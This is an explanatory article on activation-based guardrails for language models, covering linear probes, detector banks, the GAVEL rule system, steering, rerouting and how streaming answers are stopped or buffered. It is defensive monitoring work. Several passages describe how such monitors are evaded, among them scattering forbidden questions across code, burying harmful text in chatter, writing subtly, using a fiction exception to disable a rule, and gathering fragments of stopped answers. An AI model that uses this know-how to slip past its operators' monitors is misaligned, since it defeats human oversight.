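# Activation-based guardrails: stopping, steering or rerouting a language model when a concept is detected

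## What is an activation-based guardrail, and what can it do when it fires?

An activation-based guardrail is a safety mechanism that monitors a large language model's internal numbers rather than its input and output text. While the model processes a request or writes an answer, a small classifier checks those numbers for a chosen concept, such as a threat or an attempt at fraud. If it detects the concept, the system may stop the answer, replace it with other text, steer the model towards a different continuation, or send the request to another model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google runs such classifiers in public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

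### From prompt to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model runs the whole prompt through the network in one pass. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random, favoring higher scores, and appends it to the text before running the network again. A guardrail can therefore intervene between any two consecutive tokens of the answer.

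The network is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called that token's activation or hidden state. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) puts the list's length at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens only, and passes the results up. The activation for token 50 therefore reflects only the tokens up to and including token 50. At the top, the model converts the newest token's list into scores for the possible next tokens.

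### Reading a concept with a linear score

None of those thousands of numbers comes with a label. What makes them readable, where they are readable, is that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, a conjecture that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form. Each concept present in the text has its own vector, and the activation h is their sum:

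h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Now take a vector w and compute the dot product w·h, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The product splits into w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ. If w points along the vector for "threat" and lies at right angles to all the others, every term but one is zero, and the remaining term measures how much "threat" the activation contains. Adding a constant b to set the zero point gives the linear score:

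s = w·h + b

Suppose h has two numbers instead of thousands. The first tracks threats and the second tracks sport, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1. A threat against a referee might produce h = (3, 2), which scores 2. A match report with h = (0.2, 5) scores −0.8. The sport number doesn't affect either score because its weight is 0.

Real activations have sizeable components along many directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and the unwanted terms never cancel exactly. So engineers find w from examples. They run texts with and without the concept through the model and record the activations. Then they either subtract one group's average from the other's or train a small classifier to tell the groups apart. The result is a detector, which researchers usually call a probe.

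Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list evidence that models represent sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other features linearly, along with some clear counterexamples. For instance, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so two different days can have the same score along a single direction. The results can also depend on how a concept is defined. In a small model that had learned the board game Othello, linear detectors distinguished white pieces from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims about linearity are well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The same caution applies to every detector built on such a claim. Detectors need not be linear; Kramár and colleagues, for example, also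 use small neural networks.

### Thresholds and error rates

A guardrail makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the score with a threshold, and the detector fires when the score passes it. Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of cases containing the concept on which the detector fires. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the concept on which it fires.

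Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, and the detector fires on 180 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.5%. Because harmless requests are much more common, 50 of the 230 alarms, more than a fifth, are still false. Raising the detector's threshold removes some of these false alarms but also loses some of the 180 correct ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

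### The guarded decoding loop

A guardrail that watches the answer as well as the prompt adds a few operations to ordinary decoding. Once the prompt has gone through the network, the system repeats these steps:

1. Compute the activations for the newest token. The model has to do this anyway.
2. Score them with one detector, or with a detector bank, a set of detectors for different concepts.
3. Update the running state, a short memory of recent scores.
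4. Check the rules. A rule is a condition on the detectors' outputs paired with an action, for example "if this concept is present, stop".
5. If a rule's condition holds, the rule fires: carry out its action.
6. Otherwise, or if the action allows the answer to go on, sample the next token and return to step 1.

A system that monitors only prompts, like the one Kramár and colleagues studied, runs the first five steps once, before the model begins its answer.

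Step 3 is needed because scores for single tokens are noisy, and one odd word can produce a spike in a harmless paragraph. A common remedy is a running average, m = βs + (1 − β)m′, where s is the new score, m′ is the previous average and β sets how fast old scores fade. With β = 0.5 and a starting value of zero, a single score of 4 followed by zeros gives averages of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the average never reaches a threshold of 2.5. Two scores of 4 in a row give averages of 2 and then 3, so the detector fires on the second. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) prefer this kind of average in deployment because the system only has to store one number between tokens. Other designs keep the highest score so far, or record whether each concept has appeared in a window of recent tokens.

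### One request, six actions

A user might type, "Explain how phishing texts work, and write one that looks as if my bank sent it." (Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords or money.) The user may be a fraudster or someone preparing a training course for bank staff. Without a guardrail, the model writes two paragraphs of explanation and then the fake message. Suppose the guardrail has a rule, simplified from one in *GAVEL*, that fires when the model is composing text for the user and that text includes an instruction to click a link. The rule fires partway through the message, and what happens next depends on step 5.

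The system can stop sampling tokens, which leaves the user with the explanation and a message that breaks off mid-sentence. A program calling the model gets more information than the user sees. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier cuts a response short, the program receives the partial text, a stop reason of "refusal" and a field that names the category of the violation.

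With a scripted reply, generation also stops, but the user sees a message written in advance, such as "I can't write messages that impersonate a bank. Here is how to report one." Depending on the interface, the message replaces the unfinished answer or appears below it.

Redaction lets the model keep generating but removes harmful text before the user sees it. In *HiddenGuard*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a second, smaller network to score each token's harmfulness from the hidden states, then remove the harmful stretches and keep the rest of the answer. The user would see the whole explanation, then a sample message with gaps in place of the link and the call to click.

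Steering changes the activations themselves, so that at step 6 the model samples from different scores. *GAPS* (2026) gives the standard operation as

h ← h + αv

where v is a direction and α is the strength of the push. If v is the refusal direction, a direction that makes the model more likely to decline, the model may break off the message and write something like "I'd rather not draft this one for you" in its own words. If the system instead subtracts a direction for fraud, the model might finish with a harmless notice about branch opening hours. In neither case does the user see any sign of the guardrail. *GAPS* also describes conditional steering, in which a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the push. The gate can be a plain on/off switch, as in a method named CAST, or can grow with the detector's score, as in one named DSAS. The order of the layers matters here: a detector at layer 12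 can trigger a push at layer 20 during the same pass, while a detector at layer 20 has to wait for the next token before it can affect layer 12.

A method similar to steering adjusts the scores of the candidate tokens instead of the activations. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical version in which a rule turns on these adjustments for a limited number of tokens (64 in one configuration), after which the model decodes normally.

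Escalating means sending the exchange to a slower, more accurate checker, often another language model, whose verdict determines the action. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Scores below the lower one pass, scores above the upper one count as harmful, and only those in between go to the second model. Anthropic's two-stage system similarly runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on flagged traffic. If the checker clears the phishing request as training material, the user gets the complete answer, perhaps after a short pause. If not, the system takes one of the other actions.

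Finally, the system can reroute the request by ending this model's loop and starting another model on the same prompt. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this looks to the user, who sees a notice of the switch and a label on the new answer naming the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses instead. The second model may write the phishing text or may itself refuse. Anthropic does not state in the help page or the developers' guide whether the classifiers behind these features read activations, text or both, so the two documents are examples of the actions but not necessarily of activation-based detectors.

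Choosing among the six options means weighing four drawbacks. False alarms lead to over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it should have answered. Steering strong enough to change what the model does may also make its prose repetitive or incoherent. Detectors add a little compute to every token, and escalation or rerouting can require running a second model. A detector may also miss the concept, or fire wrongly, on prompts unlike those its builders used, a problem known as distribution shift.

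### Text classifiers, trained refusal and access

Most of these actions would work just as well with a separate text classifier, a second model that reads the prompt and the answer as text. A text classifier has to process all the words again, while an activation detector reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Rozenfeld and colleagues add that users can paraphrase or disguise a harmful request, but the model must still represent its meaning in order to answer. This is a reason to expect activation detectors to have an advantage, but it is not a measured result. A text classifier can move from one model to the next unchanged, whereas a detector's w has meaning only in the activation space of the model that produced it, so Ant Group's team adapted its detector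 separately to each of 29 open models.

Unlike an activation-based guardrail, refusal training changes the model's weights until it tends to refuse requests that look harmful. It provides no separate score to inspect or threshold to adjust, and changing the policy requires more training. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too easy to circumvent to serve as the only defence. Mei and colleagues point to the opposite failure, in which a crudely trained model may refuse a request for a "killer slideshow" because of the word "killer". A badly built detector could make the same mistake, but its operator could raise the threshold without retraining the model.

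A guardrail works alongside the model's own refusals, so the model can still refuse a request that passes the guardrail. According to Anthropic's developers' guide, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, unlike the guardrail's. According to an earlier Anthropic guide to its model Fable 5, both kinds arrive under the stop reason "refusal".

Only whoever runs the model can build an activation-based guardrail, because activations exist briefly in the machines' memory and reading or changing them requires software inside the serving engine. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes one such tool, a plug-in that saves the hidden states of selected layers or modifies them during generation. A company that downloads an open model and runs it can install this plug-in. Customers who use a closed model through an API receive text and a stop reason but no activations, so they can only add a text classifier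 or respond to what the provider's guardrail has done.

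## How does a bank of detectors decide that a concept is present?

After recording activations from texts with and without a concept, an engineer can use several methods to find what separates the two groups. Most of these methods look for a single direction.

### Fitting a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

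Subtracting the average activation of harmless texts from that of threatening texts gives a direction w without any training, but this method ignores how much each number in the activations varies. Suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (3, 5) in threatening texts and (1, 4) in harmless ones, so w = (2, 1). The first number tracks threats and has a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group. The second mostly tracks formality and has a standard deviation of 4. The groups' average scores differ by 5, but scores within each group have a standard deviation of 4.1, nearly all of it due to formality. If the scores are bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 27% of each group.

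Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this. When the numbers vary independently, it divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives w = (2/0.25, 1/16), or about (8, 0.06). Formality now barely affects the result, and the error falls to about 2%.

Another method uses the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. On the raw activations in this example, it would pick out formality and miss threats. Engineers can avoid this by writing matched pairs, such as the same message with and without a threat, and applying the method to the differences between their activations, which cancels out whatever the two texts share. The method doesn't determine the sign, since w and −w fit equally well, so someone has to check which of the two points toward threats.

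Training a linear probe instead adjusts w and b step by step until the score w·h + b separates the labeled examples as well as possible. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, combine this with LDA. They compute an LDA direction at every layer from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, then use 100 more prompts to pick the layer whose direction best separates the two groups. Finally, they train a linear classifier on that layer alone.

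Ermellino and colleagues report F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, F1 is at least 0.92 in areas such as finance, law and cybersecurity but only 0.80 to 0.83 on social media. On ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech, even the best models reach only the low to mid-0.70s, which they attribute to the lack of telltale words. If they are right, some of the success in finance and law may come from detecting vocabulary more than harmful intent.

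### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder finds directions before anyone has named a concept. This small network learns to rebuild activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any one time. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the activation, z is the long list, ĥ is the rebuilt activation and σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. Researchers call each entry of z a feature and hope that it corresponds to one human concept. Someone still has to find out which.

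*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) uses labeled tokens to build a detector for each concept. For the concept "bridge", it compares each feature's average value on tokens about bridges with its average on other tokens. The detector can then be the single feature with the largest difference, a weighted sum of several features, or a small decision tree. A tree can express exceptions that a weighted sum can't. For instance, it can treat slurs or demeaning stereotypes as hate unless the features for educational discussion are also active.

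Helff and colleagues also combine concepts with logical rules. In their example, "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" together imply the Golden Gate Bridge. A rule like this can fail even when every detector is right, because a sentence about the Bay Bridge also satisfies it.

Rozenfeld and colleagues are wary of sparse autoencoders because they are expensive to train and aren't guaranteed to contain the safety concept an operator needs. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* raises a further objection, that refusal and harmful compliance seem to depend on patterns spread across activation space. Its method smooths the autoencoder's directions over groups of neurons that are active together. On Llama-3-8B, the smoothing raised a measure of selective refusal by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two tests built on harmful requests, compared with an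 otherwise identical system.

### One network for 23 concepts

GAVEL, Rozenfeld and colleagues' system, uses one network to recognize many concepts instead of a separate detector for each. A broad detector trained on hate-speech data may also fire on a harmless question about an ethnic culture, because that data often combines hostility with mentions of ethnic identity. To avoid this, GAVEL detects the hostility and the topic separately, then combines them with a rule.

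It has 23 such concepts, which the researchers call cognitive elements. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks: creating content, building trust and writing database queries. Six are behaviors, including making threats and posing as a human. The other seven are topics, such as taxation, payment tools and electoral politics.

The team trained the detector for each element on 300 short examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A typical threat reads, "You will regret this unless you pay me." Running such sentences through the guarded model by themselves produced activations only weakly related to the element. So the researchers put each sentence into an excitation prompt, an instruction to revise the text while thinking about a concept such as making threats. They recorded the model's activations as it wrote the revision. Since the prompt names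 the concept, a detector could in principle learn to recognize the name instead of the behavior. The main evidence against this is GAVEL's accuracy on dialogues that contain no such instruction.

GAVEL records the output of attention, the step in each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, rather than the hidden state itself. In Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it joins the attention outputs of layers 13 to 26 end to end, giving about 57,000 numbers per token (4,096 per layer). Attention outputs gave an average true positive rate of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for activations from the feedforward block, the other main part of each layer. More than half of that gap comes from one category, racist content, where the rate was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with feedforward activations.

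A small recurrent network (three layers of 256 units) processes these vectors in segments of five tokens. Because it is recurrent, it carries a memory from one step to the next, which helps it detect threats that span several words. Its 23 outputs are probabilities that needn't add up to 1, because a single token can belong to both a threat and a passage about taxes. Each training example had a label for only one element, yet in 54% of dialogues several elements passed their thresholds on the same token. The researchers take this as a sign that the network can separate overlapping concepts, although a noisy detector would also produce overlaps.

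### From elements to rules

GAVEL keeps a list of 23 zeros and ones from one token to the next, with one entry per element. An entry is 1 if its element has appeared on any of the N most recent tokens. In the experiments, N is usually large enough to cover the whole conversation.

Rules are Boolean formulas over this list, written in a form that people can read. The one for phishing amounts to:

refuse if creating content AND (telling the user to click OR telling the user to provide something OR personal information)

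In the earlier example of the fake bank message, "creating content" comes on near the start, and the instruction to click later makes the part in parentheses true as well. Some of the other rules are:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| SQL injection (hiding commands in a database query) | writing a database query AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Tax-authority scam | threatening AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |
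| Racist content | creating content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threatening OR hate speech) |
| E-commerce scam | personal information AND payment tools AND any instruction to the user |

An operator can see which elements and which tokens made a rule fire, and can change the rule without retraining the network. The operator can also see what a rule leaves out, and these gaps cause false alarms that better detectors wouldn't prevent. For example, the election rule has no element for bias or deception, so a neutral article on how a parliament is elected satisfies it. An honest shop assistant that asks for an address and a card number satisfies the e-commerce rule.

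The long window causes a different problem, because the conditions of a rule can be met far apart. For example, a model meets both conditions of the tax-scam rule if it writes a villain's threat into a short story and much later answers a question about tax returns. Errors also accumulate over a long window. If a detector wrongly fires on one segment in 10,000, and errors on different segments are independent, it will do so at least once in about 2% of 200-segment (1,000-token) conversations.

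For operators who want a graded score, Rozenfeld and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the elements that a rule joins with AND. This keeps the score low when one element is missing. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

When a rule fires, GAVEL can stop the model, override its output with a scripted reply or steer the activations. The researchers evaluated only the alert/stop action, and only by whether rules fire on the right dialogues. They did not test how much harmful text the model writes before a stop, or how steering changes the answer.

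### Results on Mistral-7B

The main test covers nine kinds of misuse: the five in the table plus phishing, anti-LGBTQ content, romance scams and conversations that encourage delusions. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, which have 7 to 18 exchanges each, and GPT-5 checked them. Each category has 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related subjects. The researchers set aside 50 of the misuse dialogues in each category for choosing thresholds.

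GAVEL's mean balanced accuracy on Mistral-7B is 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse dialogues on which the rule fires and the share of harmless ones on which it doesn't. The false positive rate on the related harmless dialogues is 2% for elections and tax scams and rounds to zero for the other seven categories. In one of these dialogues, an assistant teaching database queries mentions that some databases "might return arbitrary results". All the baselines flagged the dialogue, but GAVEL did not.

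Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 500 dialogues, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and other experiments in the paper found higher rates. In the experiment that compared attention outputs with feedforward activations, the attention version had false positive rates of 9% for racism and 14% for e-commerce scams. On a background set of 1,000 ordinary conversations, GAVEL fired on 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a collection of chats with AI assistants, and 0.8% of those from DialogueSum, a collection of everyday dialogues.

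The 8.8% false-alarm rate on UltraChat is surprisingly high, since these are ordinary chats rather than dialogues chosen to resemble misuse. A possible reason is that users of AI assistants often ask for articles and emails, and "creating content" is half of the election rule and part of three others. This is a guess, because the researchers don't break down the false alarms by rule. Operators who expect mostly assistant chats should plan for a rate nearer 8.8% than zero until tests on their own traffic show otherwise.

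GAVEL transferred well to Spanish and Mandarin in tests of four categories, even though the detector's excitation examples were all in English. The average true positive rate was 93% in English, 96% in Spanish and 92% in Mandarin, and no false positive rate exceeded 2%. Phishing detection fell from 95% in English to 86% in Mandarin, while tax scam detection rose from 86% to 98%.

The researchers compared GAVEL with GPT-4 reading the conversations as text. GPT-4 did about as well on undisguised misuse but failed when the researchers buried the harmful passages in harmless chatter. It caught 12% of the delusion dialogues and none of the tax scams, while GAVEL caught 87% and 86%. Some of this advantage may come from the window rather than the activations, because later chatter cannot remove an element from GAVEL's list once it has appeared. A text classifier that checked each paragraph separately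 might resist the same trick. When the researchers instead told the model to avoid detection by writing subtly, GAVEL's rate on tax scams fell to 71% while GPT-4 caught 91%, though GAVEL did as well or better in the other eight categories. None of these attacks targeted GAVEL's own detector, which the team leaves to future work.

In a harder test, GAVEL caught 73% of cases of covert advertising in medical advice, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GAVEL's rule required detecting healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. Its false positive rate on 100 harmless dialogues was 1%.

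### How fair is the comparison?

The full comparison includes text classifiers, methods that alter the model's weights and other activation detectors. These are some of the averages over the nine categories, as Rozenfeld and colleagues measured them on Mistral-7B:

| Method | What it does | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | applies rules to 23 elements | 0.96 | 0.00 |
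| Llama Guard 4 | classifies text | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Plain activation classifier | detects each misuse category directly | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| RepBending | alters the model's weights | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | classifies text | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| CAST | projects activations onto a direction | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The researchers defined the misuse categories, generated the data and wrote the rules. GPT-4.1 wrote both the excitation examples and the test dialogues, so the two may share phrasing that real fraudsters don't use. The off-the-shelf text classifiers lacked these advantages and apply their own policies. OpenAI's tool scores 0.50, the same as a tool that flags nothing, in five categories, including elections and all three scams. Its policies cover things like hate and self-harm, so the low scores may have more to do with what it is meant to detect than with its accuracy.

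CAST's false positive rate of 0.60 is especially suspect because it seems to reflect a badly calibrated baseline at least as much as a weak method. CAST is a method for conditional steering, but the researchers used only its detection step, on whole dialogues joined into one string. They also report the AUC, the probability that a random misuse dialogue scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On e-commerce scams, CAST has an AUC of 0.94 but a false positive rate of 96%, so its scores rank the dialogues well but the threshold is in the wrong place. On tax scams, its AUC is 0.08, and reversing the sign of the score would raise it to 0.92.

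The plain activation classifier is a better control, since it also uses attention outputs and the same team trained it on the team's own dialogues. GAVEL beats it by four points in balanced accuracy. The classifier fires on 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing, which account for more than half of its false positives on harmless dialogues related to misuse. On ordinary conversations, the plain classifier does better than GAVEL, firing on 3% of the UltraChat conversations and none of the DialogueSum ones. Splitting misuse into elements thus seems to reduce false alarms on harmless requests that resemble misuse but increase them elsewhere.

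To test GAVEL on other people's data, the researchers had an automated tool write new elements and rules for three existing benchmarks. Detection rates ranged from 76% for phishing to 98% for homophobic content. The researchers report no false positive rates for these tests, and a detector that fired on every input would have scored 100%.

### False alarms in a bank

Every detector added to a bank is another chance of a false alarm. If n detectors err independently, each with false positive rate p, the chance that at least one fires on a harmless case is

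1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 23 detectors each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their errors are independent, and any of them can trigger an action, the combined rate is 1 − 0.999²³, or about 2.3%. Nine rules at 1% each give 8.6%, which is close to GAVEL's rate on UltraChat, though the match could be a coincidence. Banks of sparse-autoencoder features can be much larger. With 100 features at 1% each, 63% of harmless prompts would activate at least one, but only about 0.3% would activate at least five, so a rule requiring five active features would trigger far less often.

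Requiring two detectors to agree has a similar effect. If two independent detectors each fire on 1% of harmless cases, both fire on 0.01% of them (1% × 1%). The rule also misses more harmful cases. If each detector catches 95% of them, the pair catches about 90%.

All these figures assume independence, which real detectors rarely have. GAVEL's 23 outputs share one network, one set of activations and one author of training examples. If two detectors have the same false positive rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, both fire on a share

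p² + ρp(1 − p)

of harmless cases. With p = 1%, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, eleven times as high. At a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing and the rate is 1%. For detectors joined by OR, positive correlation lowers the rate, and 23 identical detectors at 0.1% would give 0.1% instead of 2.3%. The independence figure is therefore close to the worst case for OR, but for AND it can be far too optimistic.

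A small group of users can cause this kind of correlation. Suppose 1% of harmless requests come from bank employees writing genuine security notices, and the detectors for "click" and "personal information" both fire on all of these requests and on no other harmless ones. Each detector then has a false positive rate of 1%, and a rule that requires both has the same rate overall but a rate of 100% for the bank employees.

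In *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li describe a related problem with existing text guardrails, which treat categories such as self-harm and self-harm instructions as independent. They link this to poor performance on rare categories and propose adding logical reasoning about how the categories relate. A simpler approach, for estimating false alarms, is to run each complete rule, and then the whole bank, on a large sample of harmless traffic and count how often it fires. Multiplying the individual detectors' error rates is not an adequate replacement for this test.

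### When rules with different actions fire together

GAVEL attaches an action to each rule, but Rozenfeld and colleagues don't specify what happens when several rules fire on the same token. Suppose a phishing rule stops the answer, a personal-data rule triggers a scripted reply, and a rule against posing as a human triggers steering. These actions only partly conflict, since a scripted reply already involves stopping the answer, and steering has no effect once the answer has ended. An operator could rank scripted replies first, plain stops second and steering third, in which case the user would get the scripted reply.

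Two steering actions are harder to reconcile because their vectors add up. If each vector has length 4 and they point 60 degrees apart, their sum has length √48, or about 6.9, and may damage the text even if neither vector would alone. Vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. The system can cap the length of the sum or apply only the vector from the higher-ranked rule.

If the system always takes the most drastic action among the rules that fire, a false positive from any one stopping rule is enough to stop the model. The false positive rates of the stopping rules therefore combine, as they do for detectors joined by OR. This is a reason to reserve stops for a few precise rules. A less reliable rule can send the request to a slower checker instead.

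Some conflicts need an exception, such as "stop if threatening AND NOT fiction". GAVEL's rule language allows NOT, but none of the nine tested rules uses it. If the window covers the whole conversation, a single fictional passage would disable the rule for the rest of the conversation, so a user could evade it by asking for a short story first. An exception therefore needs a shorter window than the rest of the rule.

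Rules can also interfere when they fire at different times. If steering begins at token 40, it changes the activations that detectors read at higher layers, and a stop rule that would have fired at token 60 may not fire. This is harmless if steering has removed the dangerous content, but it may only have shifted the activations so that the detector misses content that is still there. Placing the detector below the steered layer avoids this problem, because steering can then affect the detector's score only through the tokens the model generates.

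## How does a guardrail stop, replace or redact an answer while it is being written?

A guardrail that acts during writing has to score the start of an answer before the rest exists, but its training data usually has just one label, harmful or harmless, for each whole exchange. For example, two answers can begin with the same two paragraphs on how phishing texts work, then one continues with a fake bank message and the other with advice on reporting such messages. The same opening paragraphs would then appear in the training data under both labels.

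### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Suppose an engineer copies the exchange's label onto every token and trains a linear detector in the usual way. A standard formula turns the score s into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 means 50%. The training penalty for each token is −log p if the label is "harmful" and −log(1 − p) if it is "harmless". When the shared opening occurs equally often under both labels, its average penalty is

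−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = 0.5, so the detector learns to give a harmless explanation an even chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues describe this problem and change how they train their detector, a linear probe that reads all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in two ways.

One change is to average each token's score with those of the previous 15 tokens during training and compute the penalty from that average, so a single odd token can't make a whole exchange look harmful. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. In use, the running average described earlier replaces the window. The team didn't try the running average in training, so the detector averages scores slightly differently in use than it did in training.

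The other change gives the tokens unequal weights in the penalty. If zₜ is the averaged score at token t, its weight is

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all scored tokens)

where τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The team set it to 1. Take a harmful exchange in which the 50 opening tokens have averaged scores of −4 and the 10 harmful ones have +4, which is just what an operator would want. With equal weights, the penalty is about 3.4 per token, nearly all of it from the opening. With the new weights, each harmful token counts about 3,000 times as much as an opening token, and the penalty falls to about 0.02. The weights always add up to 1, so a detector that scores every token of a harmful exchange low still incurs the full penalty.

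The same weights greatly increase the penalty for a false alarm. If a harmless exchange of 60 tokens has one averaged score of +4 and 59 of −4, the penalty is 3.9, compared with 0.08 under equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues intend this, because a single false alarm while an answer is being written blocks the rest of it.

They tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards, tried to get information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each version of the detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Fewer attacks succeeded with either change than with neither, and the fewest succeeded with both. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) estimates that removing either change roughly triples the attack success rate. The rate with both was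 about 1.4%, so it would be around 4% with only one.

The team also tried comparing the exchange's label with the highest probability reached so far, which is closer to how a stopping rule works. This did worse, probably because each example then adjusts the detector through only one token, which makes training harder.

These results show that the changes help catch harmful exchanges, but they don't show how early the detector fires. The team counted an attack as blocked if the detector fired at any point in the answer, even at the end, and acknowledges that this may understate the attack success rate.

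### What gets out before the detector fires

Smoothing also costs time. Suppose the running average gives each new score a weight of 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the average stands at −2 after a harmless opening:

| Score of the new token | Running average |
|---|---|
| +4 | −0.8 |
| −2 | −1.04 |
| +4 | −0.03 |
| +4 | 0.77 |
| +4 | 1.42 |

The isolated +4 in the first row does not trigger the detector. When the harmful passage starts in the third row, the detector fires on its third token. The user may already have received all three tokens by then, because the model computes a token's activations only after sampling it. If the average had been −2 when the passage began, the detector would have needed four tokens to fire.

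Weaker evidence takes longer. From a starting average of −2, tokens that each score +1.5 pass the threshold only on the ninth, and tokens that score +1 never do. In general, after k tokens with the same score s, the average is

s − (s − m₀)(1 − β)ᵏ

where m₀ is the starting average and β is the weight of each new score.

Three tokens are about two words. In a long set of instructions for making a weapon, two words hardly matter, since the reader needs the rest. But a short password may fit into three tokens, and a street address into nine. An operator who worries about short secrets must either use a larger β, which brings back some false alarms from single tokens, or hold the text back.

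Averaging often causes the smaller part of the delay. A detector's raw scores can stay low for many tokens because nothing harmful has appeared yet or because the text is ambiguous. The fake bank message might begin "Dear customer, we noticed unusual activity on your account", which reads like a real notice until the request for a password appears.

### Before, during or after the answer

A system can check the prompt before writing anything, break off midway, hold tokens in a buffer before showing them, or withdraw text that the user has already seen. To compare these, suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and would produce 600 in all. A harmful passage starts at token 201, and the detector fires on token 210:

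| What the system does | Extra wait for the first word | Harmful tokens the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before the first token, if the prompt alone makes the detector fire | almost none | 0 |
| Stops mid-answer | none | 10 |
| Stops mid-answer with a 16-token buffer | 0.3 seconds | 0 |
| Holds the whole answer until the end | 12 seconds | 0 |
| Withdraws text already shown | none | 10, until the system removes them |

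Stopping before the first token is the cleanest option because the model generates no text and the user never sees half a sentence. However, the guardrail can then use only the prompt to decide whether to stop. A trainer and a fraudster may send the same request for a sample phishing text, and a false alarm denies the trainer both the sample and the explanation.

Attackers can also make the prompt look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter the words of a forbidden question across a computer program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it. These attacks often became detectable only after the model began its answer, because the reassembled text tended to resemble the ciphers that the team's classifiers had learned to block. The team's text classifier therefore checks the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt as each batch of tokens is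 written. Checking both together also helps with coded answers, such as one that calls chemicals "food flavorings", which can look innocent without the request that set up the code.

Stopping an answer partway leaves the user with the text already written, which is useful when the opening is harmless. But a persistent attacker can collect these fragments by repeating the same request. Because the model samples at random, twenty attempts may produce twenty different fragments, so an operator should probably count stops per account as well as handling each one separately.

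A buffer delays the whole answer by a fixed amount but doesn't slow the writing. It only has to be as long as the detector's delay. If the detector in the example fired on the 40th harmful token instead of the 10th, a 16-token buffer would release the first 24 and hold back the last 16. A variation is to release text one complete sentence at a time, so the user never sees a sentence break off, though the text arrives in bursts.

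Withdrawing text is the weakest of these measures against deliberate misuse. It works only if the app displaying the answer deletes the text, and a program that receives tokens through an API can keep them. Even in a chat window, the user may already have read or copied the passage. Withdrawal makes more sense when the user is the person at risk, for example if the model produces abuse that nobody asked for. Removing the whole answer also takes away the 200 harmless tokens, which the user may still be reading.

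### What a scripted reply should say

When the phishing rule fires, the operator knows that the text resembles phishing but not why the user wanted it, so a reply that accuses the user of fraud will sometimes wrongly accuse a security trainer. A better reply might read: "A safety filter stopped this answer because it looked like a message impersonating a bank. The explanation above is complete. I can list the warning signs of such messages instead."

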